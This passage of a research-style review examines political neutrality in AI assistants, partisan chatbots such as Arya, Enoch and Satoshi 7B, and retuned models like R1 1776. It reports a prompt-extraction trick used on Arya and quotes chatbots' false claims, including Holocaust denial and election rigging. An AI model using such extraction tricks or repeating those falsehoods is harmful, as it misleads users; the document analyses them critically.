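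Presenting the range of views requires a rule for which ones count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. These criteria can conflict, because a claim's popularity may not match the evidence for it. Fisher and colleagues add that a full survey of opinion can overwhelm the reader.

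The equal-approval definition leaves more of the decision to the public. It formalises Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which editors look for wording that every major party to a dispute will accept as an accurate account of its views. Sanger, the Wikipedia co-founder, also expects readers of a neutral text to be unable to tell reliably which side its author is on.

For two groups, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be each group's average approval of answer *y* to question *x*, from 0 to 1. First discard any answer that another answer beats with one group without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*), and the neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap:

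*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, for *y* in *P*(*x*)

Stray and colleagues tested this with 7,434 Americans, who rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The questions came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to highly charged. These are average approval scores over the 20 issues:

| Type of answer | More conservative side | More liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
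| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Grok's default answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

If these averages were the scores on a single question, Grok's default would drop out at the first step because both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer. The one-sided answers would stay on the frontier because no other answer pleases their own side as much, but they would lose to the two-paragraph answer because their gaps are large. In the actual comparison, which was done issue by issue, the two-paragraph answer won 60% of the time.

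People's approval of the two-paragraph answer averaged less than 10% below their approval of an answer that took their own side. When they were asked whether the answer was fair, the drop was 2% or less. This is good evidence that balance need not drive partisans away, at least in the United States. But the participants were rating single answers to other people's questions, which is different from choosing an assistant to use every day. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%, apparently because they objected to any paragraph for the other side. Stray guesses that even the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side. A shared source may therefore be hardest to build for the most divisive questions, where it would help most.

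### Three forms of pluralism within one assistant

Sorensen and colleagues use the term "Overton pluralism" for presenting the range of reasonable views. An assistant designed for either of their two other forms, steerable and distributional pluralism, would handle the minimum-wage question differently.

A user of a steerable assistant might ask for a trade unionist's answer or a café owner's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that getting a different answer does not show that the assistant has represented the perspective faithfully. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can produce stereotypes. A café owner, for example, might get a caricature of business opinion.

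A distributional assistant aims to satisfy this condition:

*P*_M(*y*|*x*, *g*) ≈ *P*_H(*y*|*x*, *g*)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* for group *g*, and the right side is the frequency of that answer among people in the group. If 60% of Americans supported $15, the model would support it in about 60% of its replies. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a user who asked once would get only one side's view, chosen at random in proportion to its support, which wouldn't help them understand the dispute.

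Of the three, Overton pluralism comes closest to what advocates of central neutrality want, but it does not require a large developer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* proposes that a single small model can learn it. If so, a university or a public broadcaster could release a balanced derivative of an open-weight model. The argument for neutrality is separate from the argument for having only a few assistants, which depends on shared trust and easier auditing.

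### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible in principle. The moderate position between left and right is itself a political position, and the ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance. Silence isn't neutral either, because it tends to help whichever side is already stronger. For example, an assistant that says nothing about the minimum wage leaves the existing law unchallenged. No one can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions of the assistant's maker are hidden.

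They also describe practical obstacles to neutrality. Training data and human feedback carry biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer because its output is partly random. They cite LeCun on this point, whose case for many assistants rests on the same premise.

They disagree with him beyond that point. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as "a matter of degree", so an assistant can be more or less neutral even if none is completely neutral. Similarly, people expect judges to be fair without supposing that they have no opinions. The impossibility argument shows that a company should not advertise perfect neutrality.

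Accepting that neutrality comes in degrees doesn't settle the wider dispute in favour of central assistants. One of the eight approximations to neutrality that Fisher and colleagues propose, "neutrality through diversity", is a market of differently biased assistants. Such a market works only if users know each assistant's bias, which developers rarely disclose. Fisher and colleagues also suggest a "political nutrition label" that would break down an assistant's leanings by type and list likely sources of bias.

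### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to keep ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. The model may mirror a user's tone, but "its reasoning, coverage, and factual grounding must remain neutral". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states a similar principle of not "steering users with an agenda".

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Neutrality is not among them. The closest is probably human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared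 the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic calls its approach "even-handedness", and the aims it published in November 2025 combine several of the definitions above. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms their supporters would recognise. These aims can conflict. One of the character traits Anthropic has used in training is that Claude should not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but a good persuasive essay on the minimum wage might do that. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

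Anthropic applies these standards to its own platforms, but businesses that use Claude through its API may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic is therefore committed to neutrality in its own assistant while also selling access to a model that customers can use to build assistants that are not neutral.

### Someone has to choose the middle

A survey can take only some of the choice away from the developer. Stray and colleagues gave participants two positions on the minimum wage, for and against $15, which left out anyone who preferred $12 or wanted to abolish the federal minimum. They suggest identifying positions from public opinion data instead. With *n* people and room for *k* positions, a method called proportionally representative clustering guarantees a place to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. In a survey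 of 1,000 people with room for four positions, the threshold is 250, so a group of 60 who wanted to abolish the federal minimum would have no guarantee. Somebody must also choose *k* and decide whose opinions to survey, a difficult choice for a product that people use in many countries.

Another complaint is that equal treatment of unequal groups preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities often have less power, and that equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one. They add that people dispute which side is the powerful one, and that favouring either would drive the other away from the shared source. Their point about minorities fails when the weaker side is the larger one, as it may be when many low-paid workers face fewer employers. Their point about keeping everyone on the same source is stronger, though it means the weaker side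 must accept a disadvantage for the sake of common ground.

### Balance and settled facts

An assistant that balances everything will sometimes present a settled matter as open. Fisher and colleagues thought models should answer directly when asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In their test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%.

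Defenders of neutrality reply that it should apply only to questions that are in dispute. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which can be conclusively verified or are accepted by the overwhelming majority of people. Stray thinks it would be tiresome for an assistant to hedge every time it mentions that the earth is round. Most political questions involve both facts and values. How many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate is a question of fact, even if economists disagree about the estimate, but how many lost jobs would be acceptable in return for higher pay is a question of values. A good answer reports the evidence on job losses, including how uncertain it is, and presents the range of views on the tradeoff.

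The equal-approval method is weaker on questions of fact, because people can approve of something false. Stray and colleagues expect their method to encourage accuracy anyway, since each side will mark down the other's misleading arguments. That is plausible when an error helps only one side, but less so when both sides share a misconception. Stray and colleagues leave the question to future research, and their study deliberately used issues that depend on values.

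### One centre, one target

A government can more easily change what people read if it has to pressure only a few companies, and American politicians have already begun to do this. The most direct reply is that a published standard makes it easier to notice when a company gives in. If a company tells its model to treat a subject differently, outsiders can compare the new standard with the old one, as Mowshowitz did with the Model Spec, and can rerun the same tests on the model. This helps only if the company changes its published rules or independent testers notice the change in the model's answers.

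Companies also have their own reasons to give in to officials. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed among its goals protecting the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. Any business has such a goal, but officials who can threaten that licence gain some influence over the model. Several independent central assistants would be harder to capture than one, and open-weight models would give people an alternative if all of them gave in. Stray and colleagues, who want "a number of" trusted models and do not object to partisan ones, could accept both safeguards.

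### An assistant that adapts to each user

Fisher and colleagues include "reflective neutrality" among their eight approximations, in which the assistant mirrors each user's bias so that the developer favours nobody. They suggest that a developer could do this with a low-rank adapter for each user or, with fewer resources, a stored system prompt. Asked about the minimum wage, the assistant would tell a user on the left mostly about poverty pay and a user on the right mostly about lost jobs.

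This assistant would take a side in every conversation and leave out part of the range of reasonable views. It would also break uniform neutrality, because identical questions would get different answers. Yet it could pass a test of matched requests, since it would serve both users equally well, and it could appear to beat a balanced assistant on approval. In Stray and colleagues' data, people rated answers from their own side about 0.75 and the two-paragraph answer just under 0.70. Their definition rules this out by asking both groups to rate the same text, but a company that asked users to rate only their own replies would reward flattery.

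An assistant that mirrors each user's politics treats users equally, but it isn't neutral about the issue. It also gives up the shared account that was the reason for having central assistants. In practice it would be a collection of partisan assistants under one brand, with no disclosure of their slants.

Some adaptation is harmless. A user who asks for the socialist case knows what they are getting, and simpler vocabulary or a warmer tone need not alter the substance. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that the company's personalisation settings "don't change the facts". That is necessary but not sufficient, because an assistant can slant an answer by choosing among true facts. OpenAI's stricter rule, that coverage must also stay neutral, is better. It will be harder to follow as assistants learn more about their users, and the updated Model Spec has a new section on how memories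 and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. An auditor could check for this neutrality by asking an assistant the same open question from a left-wing and a right-wing user's account, then comparing which facts and arguments each answer leaves out.

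## Partisan and movement chatbots that have been built

Hobbyists, small companies and activists have built chatbots that take a political side. Some retrained an open-weight model and published the weights. Others may have only written a system prompt, and Donald Trump's media company seems mainly to have narrowed the list of websites that its search assistant cites. Only the retrained models are evidence of what retuning does, and it is unclear whether several of the best-known chatbots were retrained.

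### GPT-4chan and its removal from Hugging Face

The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan in June 2022. *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022) describes it as a fine-tuned version of GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters. Kilcher trained it on an existing dataset of three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan.

Kilcher was not trying to serve a movement. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he got the idea when Elon Musk claimed that Twitter had far more bots than it admitted. He set the model posting on 4chan, where by his own count it wrote about 30,000 messages. The model card, the documentation published with the model, warned of racism, antisemitism and other hate speech. The Gradient reports that the card also advised against using the model in the real world without strict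 limits, though Kilcher himself had used it on a public forum.

Kilcher also called the model "more truthful" than any other GPT because it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-3 on a benchmark called TruthfulQA, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. A model trained on the writing of habitual contrarians might do well on TruthfulQA simply because the benchmark mostly asks about popular misconceptions. The score is no evidence that the model's claims about Jews or immigrants are accurate.

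Kilcher had published the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The company at first left them up and disabled only the widget that let visitors try the model in a browser. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but in a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, he argued that the warnings were clear and that researchers could learn from comparing the model with GPT-3.

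Critics wanted tighter control over GPT-4chan. In the discussion on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, one critic pointed to medical datasets such as MIMIC, whose applicants must pass a course in research ethics. Someone replied, demanding an example of harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-J, or "a simple database of swear words", did not. In another thread, *Conditions for availability*, a user suggested requiring people to state their planned research before downloading the model. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever*, João Gui, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, wanted the weights removed altogether because people had already downloaded them more than a thousand times.

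Hugging Face restricted access to the model and soon afterwards blocked all downloads. A host therefore has some power over a derivative, even when the developer of the base model has none. That power was limited, because the Internet Archive has an entry for the model dated 7 June 2022 and nobody could recall the copies people already had.

### Satoshi 7B, a model with a declared bias

Satoshi 7B is a clearer case of deliberate political retuning. Its developer, Spirit of Satoshi, wanted an assistant that would teach people about Bitcoin and also argue for Austrian economics, a free-market school, and for "non-woke" politics. According to the model card, it is built on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023.

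According to the card, the team experimented with open models for almost nine months before writing its own set of questions and answers. It fine-tuned all of the base model's weights on this set, rather than training a low-rank adapter, and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO).

According to the card, the model will "intentionally present a strong bitcoin maximalist, Austro-libertarian, 'non-woke' bias". A Bitcoin maximalist thinks Bitcoin is the only cryptocurrency worth having. Aleksandar Svetski of the project justified the bias by telling Bitcoin News that "all language models represent a worldview", an argument similar to the one LeCun and Torba make for their own plans. One of the card's sample answers begins "Yes, taxation is theft" and continues for a paragraph without mentioning that anyone disagrees.

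The team tested the model by writing 250 more questions with expected answers and having GPT-4 judge whether each model's replies matched them. Satoshi 7B equalled or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in most categories, with its biggest win in "basedness", from internet slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology. Because the team wrote the expected answers, the results are good evidence that the training moved the model's views where the team wanted them, but they do little to show that it knows more about economics than GPT-4. The model card also lists outdated information and invented facts as risks.

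The project did not last. An engineer who had worked on it wrote in *A Bitcoin-native LLM* that it had come too early and could not raise more money. The team shut down its hosted version, but anyone who shares their contact details can still download the weights and run them.

### Mike Adams's Neo and Enoch

Mike Adams, who runs the conspiracy website Natural News and the video platform Brighteon, announced a chatbot in December 2023. Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023) quotes his plan for a free model about herbs, nutrition and alternative medicine that would run on people's own computers, where "Big Tech, Big Government and Big Pharma" could not censor it. Adams said the early versions, called Neo, were built on Mistral 7B and an uncensored variant of it.

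*How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) draws on reporting by the Australian outlet Crikey. Kremidas-Courtney writes that Neo was trained on more than 100,000 Natural News articles and that people have used it to draft petitions against vaccines. He also claims that Neo never corrects a falsehood, but his article argues for regulation and reports no test of this. VICE's *AI chatbots are being programmed to spread conspiracy theories* repeats Adams's description of the training material as content "typically censored or missing from search engines and other LLMs".

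Adams's later model is called Enoch. In a Telegram post, Brighteon advertised a 12-billion-parameter version that came installed on phones and laptops and produced five or six tokens a second without a graphics chip. That is roughly as fast as most people read. A model of this size can't be a simple fine-tune of Mistral 7B, so Enoch probably has a different base model, but it is unclear which.

In another post, Brighteon called Enoch the only AI "trained on reality" and offered a sample in which it agreed that climate change is "a junk science hoax". The prompt had asked it to explain why climate change is one, so the sample shows that Enoch will accept a false premise, but not how it would answer an open question.

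Myers and Thompson (2025) examined Enoch and Gab's Arya in the *New York Times* article *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars*. The chatbots' answers promoted Christian nationalism and described protests as political violence while playing down the actions of violent right-wing groups.

### Gab's characters and Arya's instructions

Gab opened its chatbot platform in January 2024. A month later, *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* (Gilbert) reported 91 characters on it, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. Gab labelled some of them parodies, but not Hitler or Trump. Users could also create their own characters with any worldview they liked.

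Gilbert's WIRED report also published the instructions for Arya, the default chatbot, which Arya had listed in response to prompts designed to extract them. Forum users were trying similar tricks. One, mozz, asked Arya to pretend to be an AI researcher looking for its own system prompt. According to the list WIRED obtained, Arya was to believe that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated, climate change is a scam and the 2020 election was rigged. It was also to oppose vaccines, treat the "great replacement" (a conspiracy theory about immigration) as a valid phenomenon, and always say "illegal aliens" instead of "undocumented immigrants".

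Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when people ask for them, but this list is probably genuine. Arya's answers on the election and the climate matched it, and Torba did not deny the allegations. He told WIRED that the platform was "unbiased and uncensored" because it allowed various views, and added, "Clearly, we have built something people want."

A system prompt does not retune a model, and WIRED could not establish which model Arya was built on. *Gab AI*, a report by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate (formerly the Foundation to Combat Antisemitism), states that Gab trained the model on posts from its own network, but also that there is no public information about the training, so it does not settle whether Gab retuned a model. The report gives better evidence of what Arya wrote after July 2025, when users of X could tag its account and get a public reply. About a quarter of Arya's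 posts touched on Jews, antisemitism or Israel. Some disputed the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and one presented the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as a false-flag operation.

Other fringe sites have had less success. WIRED reported that 8kun, a forum associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory, was training a chatbot on its users' posts. The results were practically incoherent in early 2024.

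### Uncensored AI

Jason Dick and Troy Weber founded Uncensored AI in Omaha, Nebraska, in February 2023. The chatbot's base model and the method they used to shape its answers are unknown. They advertise "unfiltered information" rather than a political side. Thomas and Schumann (June 2026) reported in *Uncensored AI* that conservative influencers were posting screenshots of the chatbot's answers on X as support for conspiracy theories.

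NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information sources, had collected examples of the chatbot's answers. In one, it wrote that Democrats had plotted to rig the 2020 election against Trump. In another, it suggested that attempts to assassinate him had ties to a government programme, and the influencer who posted the answer took this as a sign that the attempts were staged. When Thomas and Schumann tested the chatbot on European subjects for Euronews, it denied the Holocaust and claimed that the EU rigs national elections. But it sometimes gave a thoughtful answer when they repeated a question.

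These answers are hard to place on one political side, since a loyal Trump supporter would be unlikely to accuse him of faking an attempt on his life. The chatbot may favour whichever conspiracy theory a question suggests. An influencer can also keep asking until the chatbot gives the answer they want to screenshot, so the posts on X are weak evidence of what it usually writes.

### Truth Social's search assistant

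Trump's social network, Truth Social, launched a test version of Truth Search AI in August 2025. It runs on technology from Perplexity, the company that made R1 1776. Perplexity's main product, an "answer engine", searches the web and has a language model write an answer from the pages it finds. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) noted at the launch that users might see results from only a narrow set of mostly pro-Trump outlets. eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity* reported that Devin Nunes, the chief executive of Trump's media company, promised to refine and expand the search using feedback.

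The sources were still narrow in 2026. When a writer for Columbia Journalism Review asked the chatbot for the latest news on the Iran war, all ten of its citations were to Fox News.

Truth Search is not known to be a derivative, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had fine-tuned it to be conservative. Its owner seems to have relied on choosing its sources, which costs less than retraining and is easy to reverse. This approach should work best on news, where the model has to rely on what it has just read, and less well on older questions such as abortion or taxation, where it can draw on views it picked up in training.

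### Do the conservative chatbots answer conservatively?

Around autumn 2025, Brookings gave Arya, Truth Search and five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) two political quizzes, the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz. The Pew quiz uses 16 questions to sort Americans into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

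The researchers asked each question in a new chat and told the chatbot to choose one of the listed answers. If it refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. They collected three answers to every question and entered the most common one in the quiz, or the median if all three differed.

Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both axes of the Political Compass Test, and Pew's quiz classed it as "faith and flag conservative". Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined. Truth Search, on the other hand, came out on the liberal side of both axes, and Pew's quiz classed it as "outsider left". That is much the same as most of the mainstream chatbots that answered. (Gemini consistently refused.)

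The faults that Röttger and colleagues found in the forced-choice format all apply here. But every chatbot got the same wording, and a gap as wide as Arya's is unlikely to come from wording alone. The finding on Truth Search is less certain, because that chatbot's distance from the centre depends more on the choice of questions and their phrasing. Short quizzes also can't show how these chatbots behave over a long conversation.

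Arya was also inconsistent. Its answers varied on 34 of the 80 questions (42.5%), and on some it gave three different answers in three attempts. Entering only the most common answer to each question hides this variation. A single answer from Arya may be quite unlike its average, which might help explain why the *Washington Post* got so many left-leaning replies from a chatbot that Brookings scored so far to the right.

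Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to fine-tuning, but a forceful system prompt could produce the same quiz answers. Perhaps a better clue is that Arya sometimes garbled the option it was choosing, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". Instructions alone seldom make a competent model garble words it has just read, so somebody may have altered the weights clumsily, though a fault in the software that runs the model is equally possible.

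Truth Search sometimes cited irrelevant articles. When asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, it cited only one article about public broadcasting, and the others covered subjects such as education and the Chinese Communist Party. Users who trust conservative outlets may take the links as a sign that the answer is conservative too, even though the model is still giving the left-leaning answers it would have given without them.

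### Left-wing characters made by their opponents

Gab also has left-leaning characters, including Joe Biden, a transgender-rights activist called Dakota and one named Far-Left Helen. WIRED found that Helen described Gab and Torba as part of a far-right extremist movement that promotes bigotry, and that Dakota called Torba's actions "reprehensible". In a narrow sense, this supports Torba's claim to allow various views. But his company chose and named these characters, and a socialist would probably not have used the name Far-Left Helen.

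In 2023, 4chan users made cruder chatbots of people they disliked by adapting Meta's LLaMA, an early open-weight model, and the commercial service Character.AI, according to extremism researchers at GNET (2023). One was "Antifa Patty", a vegan obsessed with TikTok who called most prompts racist or capitalist. Sorensen and colleagues worry that a steerable model will produce stereotypes by accident, but these users produced them deliberately.

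The most serious left-wing model of this kind came from David Rozado, who built it as a demonstration alongside a right-wing one. No left-wing movement made any of these models for its own supporters. A socialist, green or European party may have built one unnoticed, since reporters and watchdogs had more reason to investigate Gab than a small party's campaign chatbot.

### What the makers disclose

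| Chatbot | Base model | Source of its politics | How its makers describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | GPT-J 6B | Fine-tuning | An experiment, with warnings about hate speech |
| Satoshi 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Fine-tuning and preference training | Libertarian and "non-woke" |
| Neo | Mistral 7B and an uncensored variant, according to Adams | Training on Natural News articles | A source of censored knowledge |
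| Enoch | Unclear | Probably training | "Trained on reality" |
| Arya | Unclear | A system prompt, perhaps with fine-tuning | Right-wing to Gab's users, "unbiased" to WIRED |
| Uncensored AI | Unknown | Unknown | "Unfiltered" |
| Truth Search | Perplexity's service | Choice of sources | "Direct, reliable answers" |

GPT-4chan and Satoshi 7B are certainly retuned models. Neo is one if Adams described it accurately, and Enoch probably is too. It is doubtful whether Arya, the most famous of them, is retuned, so citing its behaviour as evidence of what fine-tuning does is risky.

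Only Satoshi 7B's makers state its politics, base model and training method in one place. Most other makers instead advertise their chatbots as free from bias or censorship. This is a problem for the argument from disclosure, because makers who regard their own views as plain reality may not think they have a political side to disclose.

### Partisan opinions and false facts

Whether taxation is theft is a question of values, so someone who knows that Satoshi 7B is a libertarian model can treat its answer as a libertarian's opinion. Someone who knows Arya's political leaning can likewise recognize "illegal aliens", the phrase it is instructed to use, as a slanted term for real people.

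Other instructions on Arya's list tell it to state falsehoods, including that Trump won the 2020 election and that climate change is a scam. Enoch makes the same false claim about the climate, and Uncensored AI has denied the Holocaust. Mullainathan and Shleifer's careful reader compares slanted sources, but that method fails when one of them makes things up. Arya and a left-wing assistant will give different names when asked who won in 2020, and a person cannot work out which is right from the assistants' politics.

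A builder could retune a model to argue for lower immigration or against abortion and still have it report election results and vaccine trials accurately. Torba and Adams chose not to do this, and the disputed facts are the main selling point for Adams, who markets his models as a source of information that others suppress.

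## Models retuned for states, nations and faiths

Models retuned for national or religious purposes are often easier to study than Arya, because many of their makers name the base model. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1. In 2025 an American company trained it to stop following the Chinese government's line, while a Chinese company and a Chinese university trained it to avoid sensitive subjects more reliably. An Indian company offered a version that discussed China freely but would not discuss India's prime minister.

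### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity released R1 1776 on 18 February 2025 and named it after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The company wrote on the model card that it had trained DeepSeek-R1 further "to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship".

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Experts first picked about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity used these to build a classifier, a program that recognises text about them in several languages, and kept the user prompts it flagged with high confidence. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, the company used only prompts from people who had explicitly agreed to let it train on them, and removed any that contained personal information. This left 40,000 prompts.

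Perplexity then paired each prompt with a factual answer. It added a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style, because R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it replies. It then fine-tuned R1 on this data. Perplexity described finding accurate, well-reasoned answers as one of the hardest parts of the project, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose their source.

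To test the result, Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how far each model evaded the question or gave a sanitised reply.

| Model | Share of sensitive prompts censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 5% |
| o3-mini | About 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

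The judges also seem to have counted some ordinary caution as censorship, since Claude scored 5% even though Anthropic has no reason to protect Beijing. The gap between R1 and R1 1776 is far too large to be explained by this miscounting.

The retuning barely reduced R1's ability. On three standard tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, R1 and the retuned R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition for strong school mathematicians, R1 scored 80.96% and R1 1776 scored 79.8%, a difference of about a third of one problem.

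### An independent test of R1 1776

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) checked Perplexity's result with a program they built to search for topics a model will not discuss, because a fixed list of questions can only find refusals that its writers expect. The researchers ran the program on a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters.

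At full precision, the model answered questions on the Chinese political topics tested. A compressed version stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. In both English and Chinese, it refused ten groups of topics that the full version would discuss. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full version described protests led by students and workers, while the compressed one apologised and said it could not answer.

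Compression is routine, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the service the company sold to developers ran the compressed model, although the company had evaluated the full one. Perplexity's perfect score may well have been correct for the full model, but some of its customers were using a model that still censored its answers. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April, about seven weeks after the release.

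Rager and colleagues measured only refusals and left subtler bias to future research. The China Media Project has looked for such bias in other retrained Chinese models. Its sister publication, Lingua Sinica, reported that even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still claimed that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. The retrained models that Colville and colleagues tested also kept some Chinese information guidance, but these results do not show how much of it remains in R1 1776.

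### Is R1 1776 neutral or American?

Some critics think Perplexity replaced one government's view with another's. The blog post *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025) accuses the company of "swapping one form of censorship for another". In a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page titled *Sad to see global research being torn apart because of political stance*, one user wrote that neither Perplexity nor DeepSeek had overcome its biases. Both critics point to the model's name, which suggests that Perplexity was appealing to American patriotism but is poor evidence of what the model writes.

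Perplexity's test could not have detected an American slant, which is a better reason for doubt. The judges looked for evasion and sanitising, so a model that recited the US State Department's position on all 300 topics would have passed easily if it answered at length and without hesitation. GPT-4o's perfect score shows only that it was willing to answer, and the same is true of R1 1776's.

All 300 topics were ones that the Chinese government censors, so Perplexity had no training examples or test questions aimed at subjects that embarrass the American government. The company's promise of "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in the model card goes well beyond what it measured.

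Whether the new answers are American also depends on the question. Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and stating this fact doesn't make an answer pro-American just because the US government agrees with it. But when the question is whether other countries should recognise Taiwan, an American company's idea of a good answer could easily carry American assumptions. Perplexity has not disclosed its sources, so outsiders can't check how it handled such questions.

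Researchers could test R1 1776 by asking it matched questions about China and the United States, such as one about detention in Xinjiang and one about detention at Guantánamo Bay. Judges from several countries could then compare how readily R1 1776 and the original R1 reported abuses by each government. R1 1776 gives people much more information about subjects that Beijing suppresses, but so far nobody has shown that it is neutral.

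### What Chinese law requires of a model

DeepSeek-R1 avoided these subjects partly because of Chinese law. Article 4 of the main rules, the July 2023 *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and not to generate content that the law prohibits. The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, including patriotism, harmony and democracy. Taken literally, the list would rule out very little, so much depends on how officials apply it.

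Before a company can legally offer a model to the public in China, Colville and colleagues write, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which answers to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The company must explain how it labelled and vetted its training data, and submit the questions it used to test the model and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model give an incomplete answer. The regulator's staff reportedly run extensive tests of their own. The *Financial Times* reported that staff asked models about politically sensitive topics and about Xi Jinping, according to *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025).

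The regulator does not publish its pass mark, but a May 2025 document from a standards committee under its authority gives some idea of it. The document lists 31 criteria for a model's output, with the core socialist values first. Colville and colleagues also examined sample test questions that the committee appears to have written. One, listed under separatism, is how to use social media to promote democracy in Taiwan. Another, listed under subversion, is how artists display controversial works in public. The rules also require accurate and reliable output, but *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* observes that the political requirement tends to take precedence when it conflicts with accuracy.

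Enforcement has since become stricter. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the change this year mainly to labeling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

The Interim Measures exempt developers who do not serve the public in China, so the law does not require a Chinese company to censor a model that it offers only abroad. In practice the rules still affect people in other countries, because companies tend to build one model for both markets. Colville and colleagues tested Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. The published weights, which foreign developers can download, gave answers close to the government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. On Moonshot's international website, where the model could search the web, it answered some of the same questions in a balanced way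 and cited groups such as Human Rights Watch.

### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 retuned in the opposite direction from Perplexity's. DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project, Baptista reported for Reuters.

R1 already refused most sensitive questions, but a company running its own copy does not get the filters that DeepSeek uses in its app. This is probably part of the reason a stricter version was needed. If more of the censorship is in the weights, the company has less to add to satisfy the regulator.

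Zhejiang University and Huawei describe the training in the project's documentation, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework"). The developers wrote examples in Chinese and English based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example included a safe reply and the reasoning that led to it. They fine-tuned R1 on these examples, applied preference training and then tested it for safety and general ability. They published the weights, but running the model takes at least eight of Huawei's AI servers.

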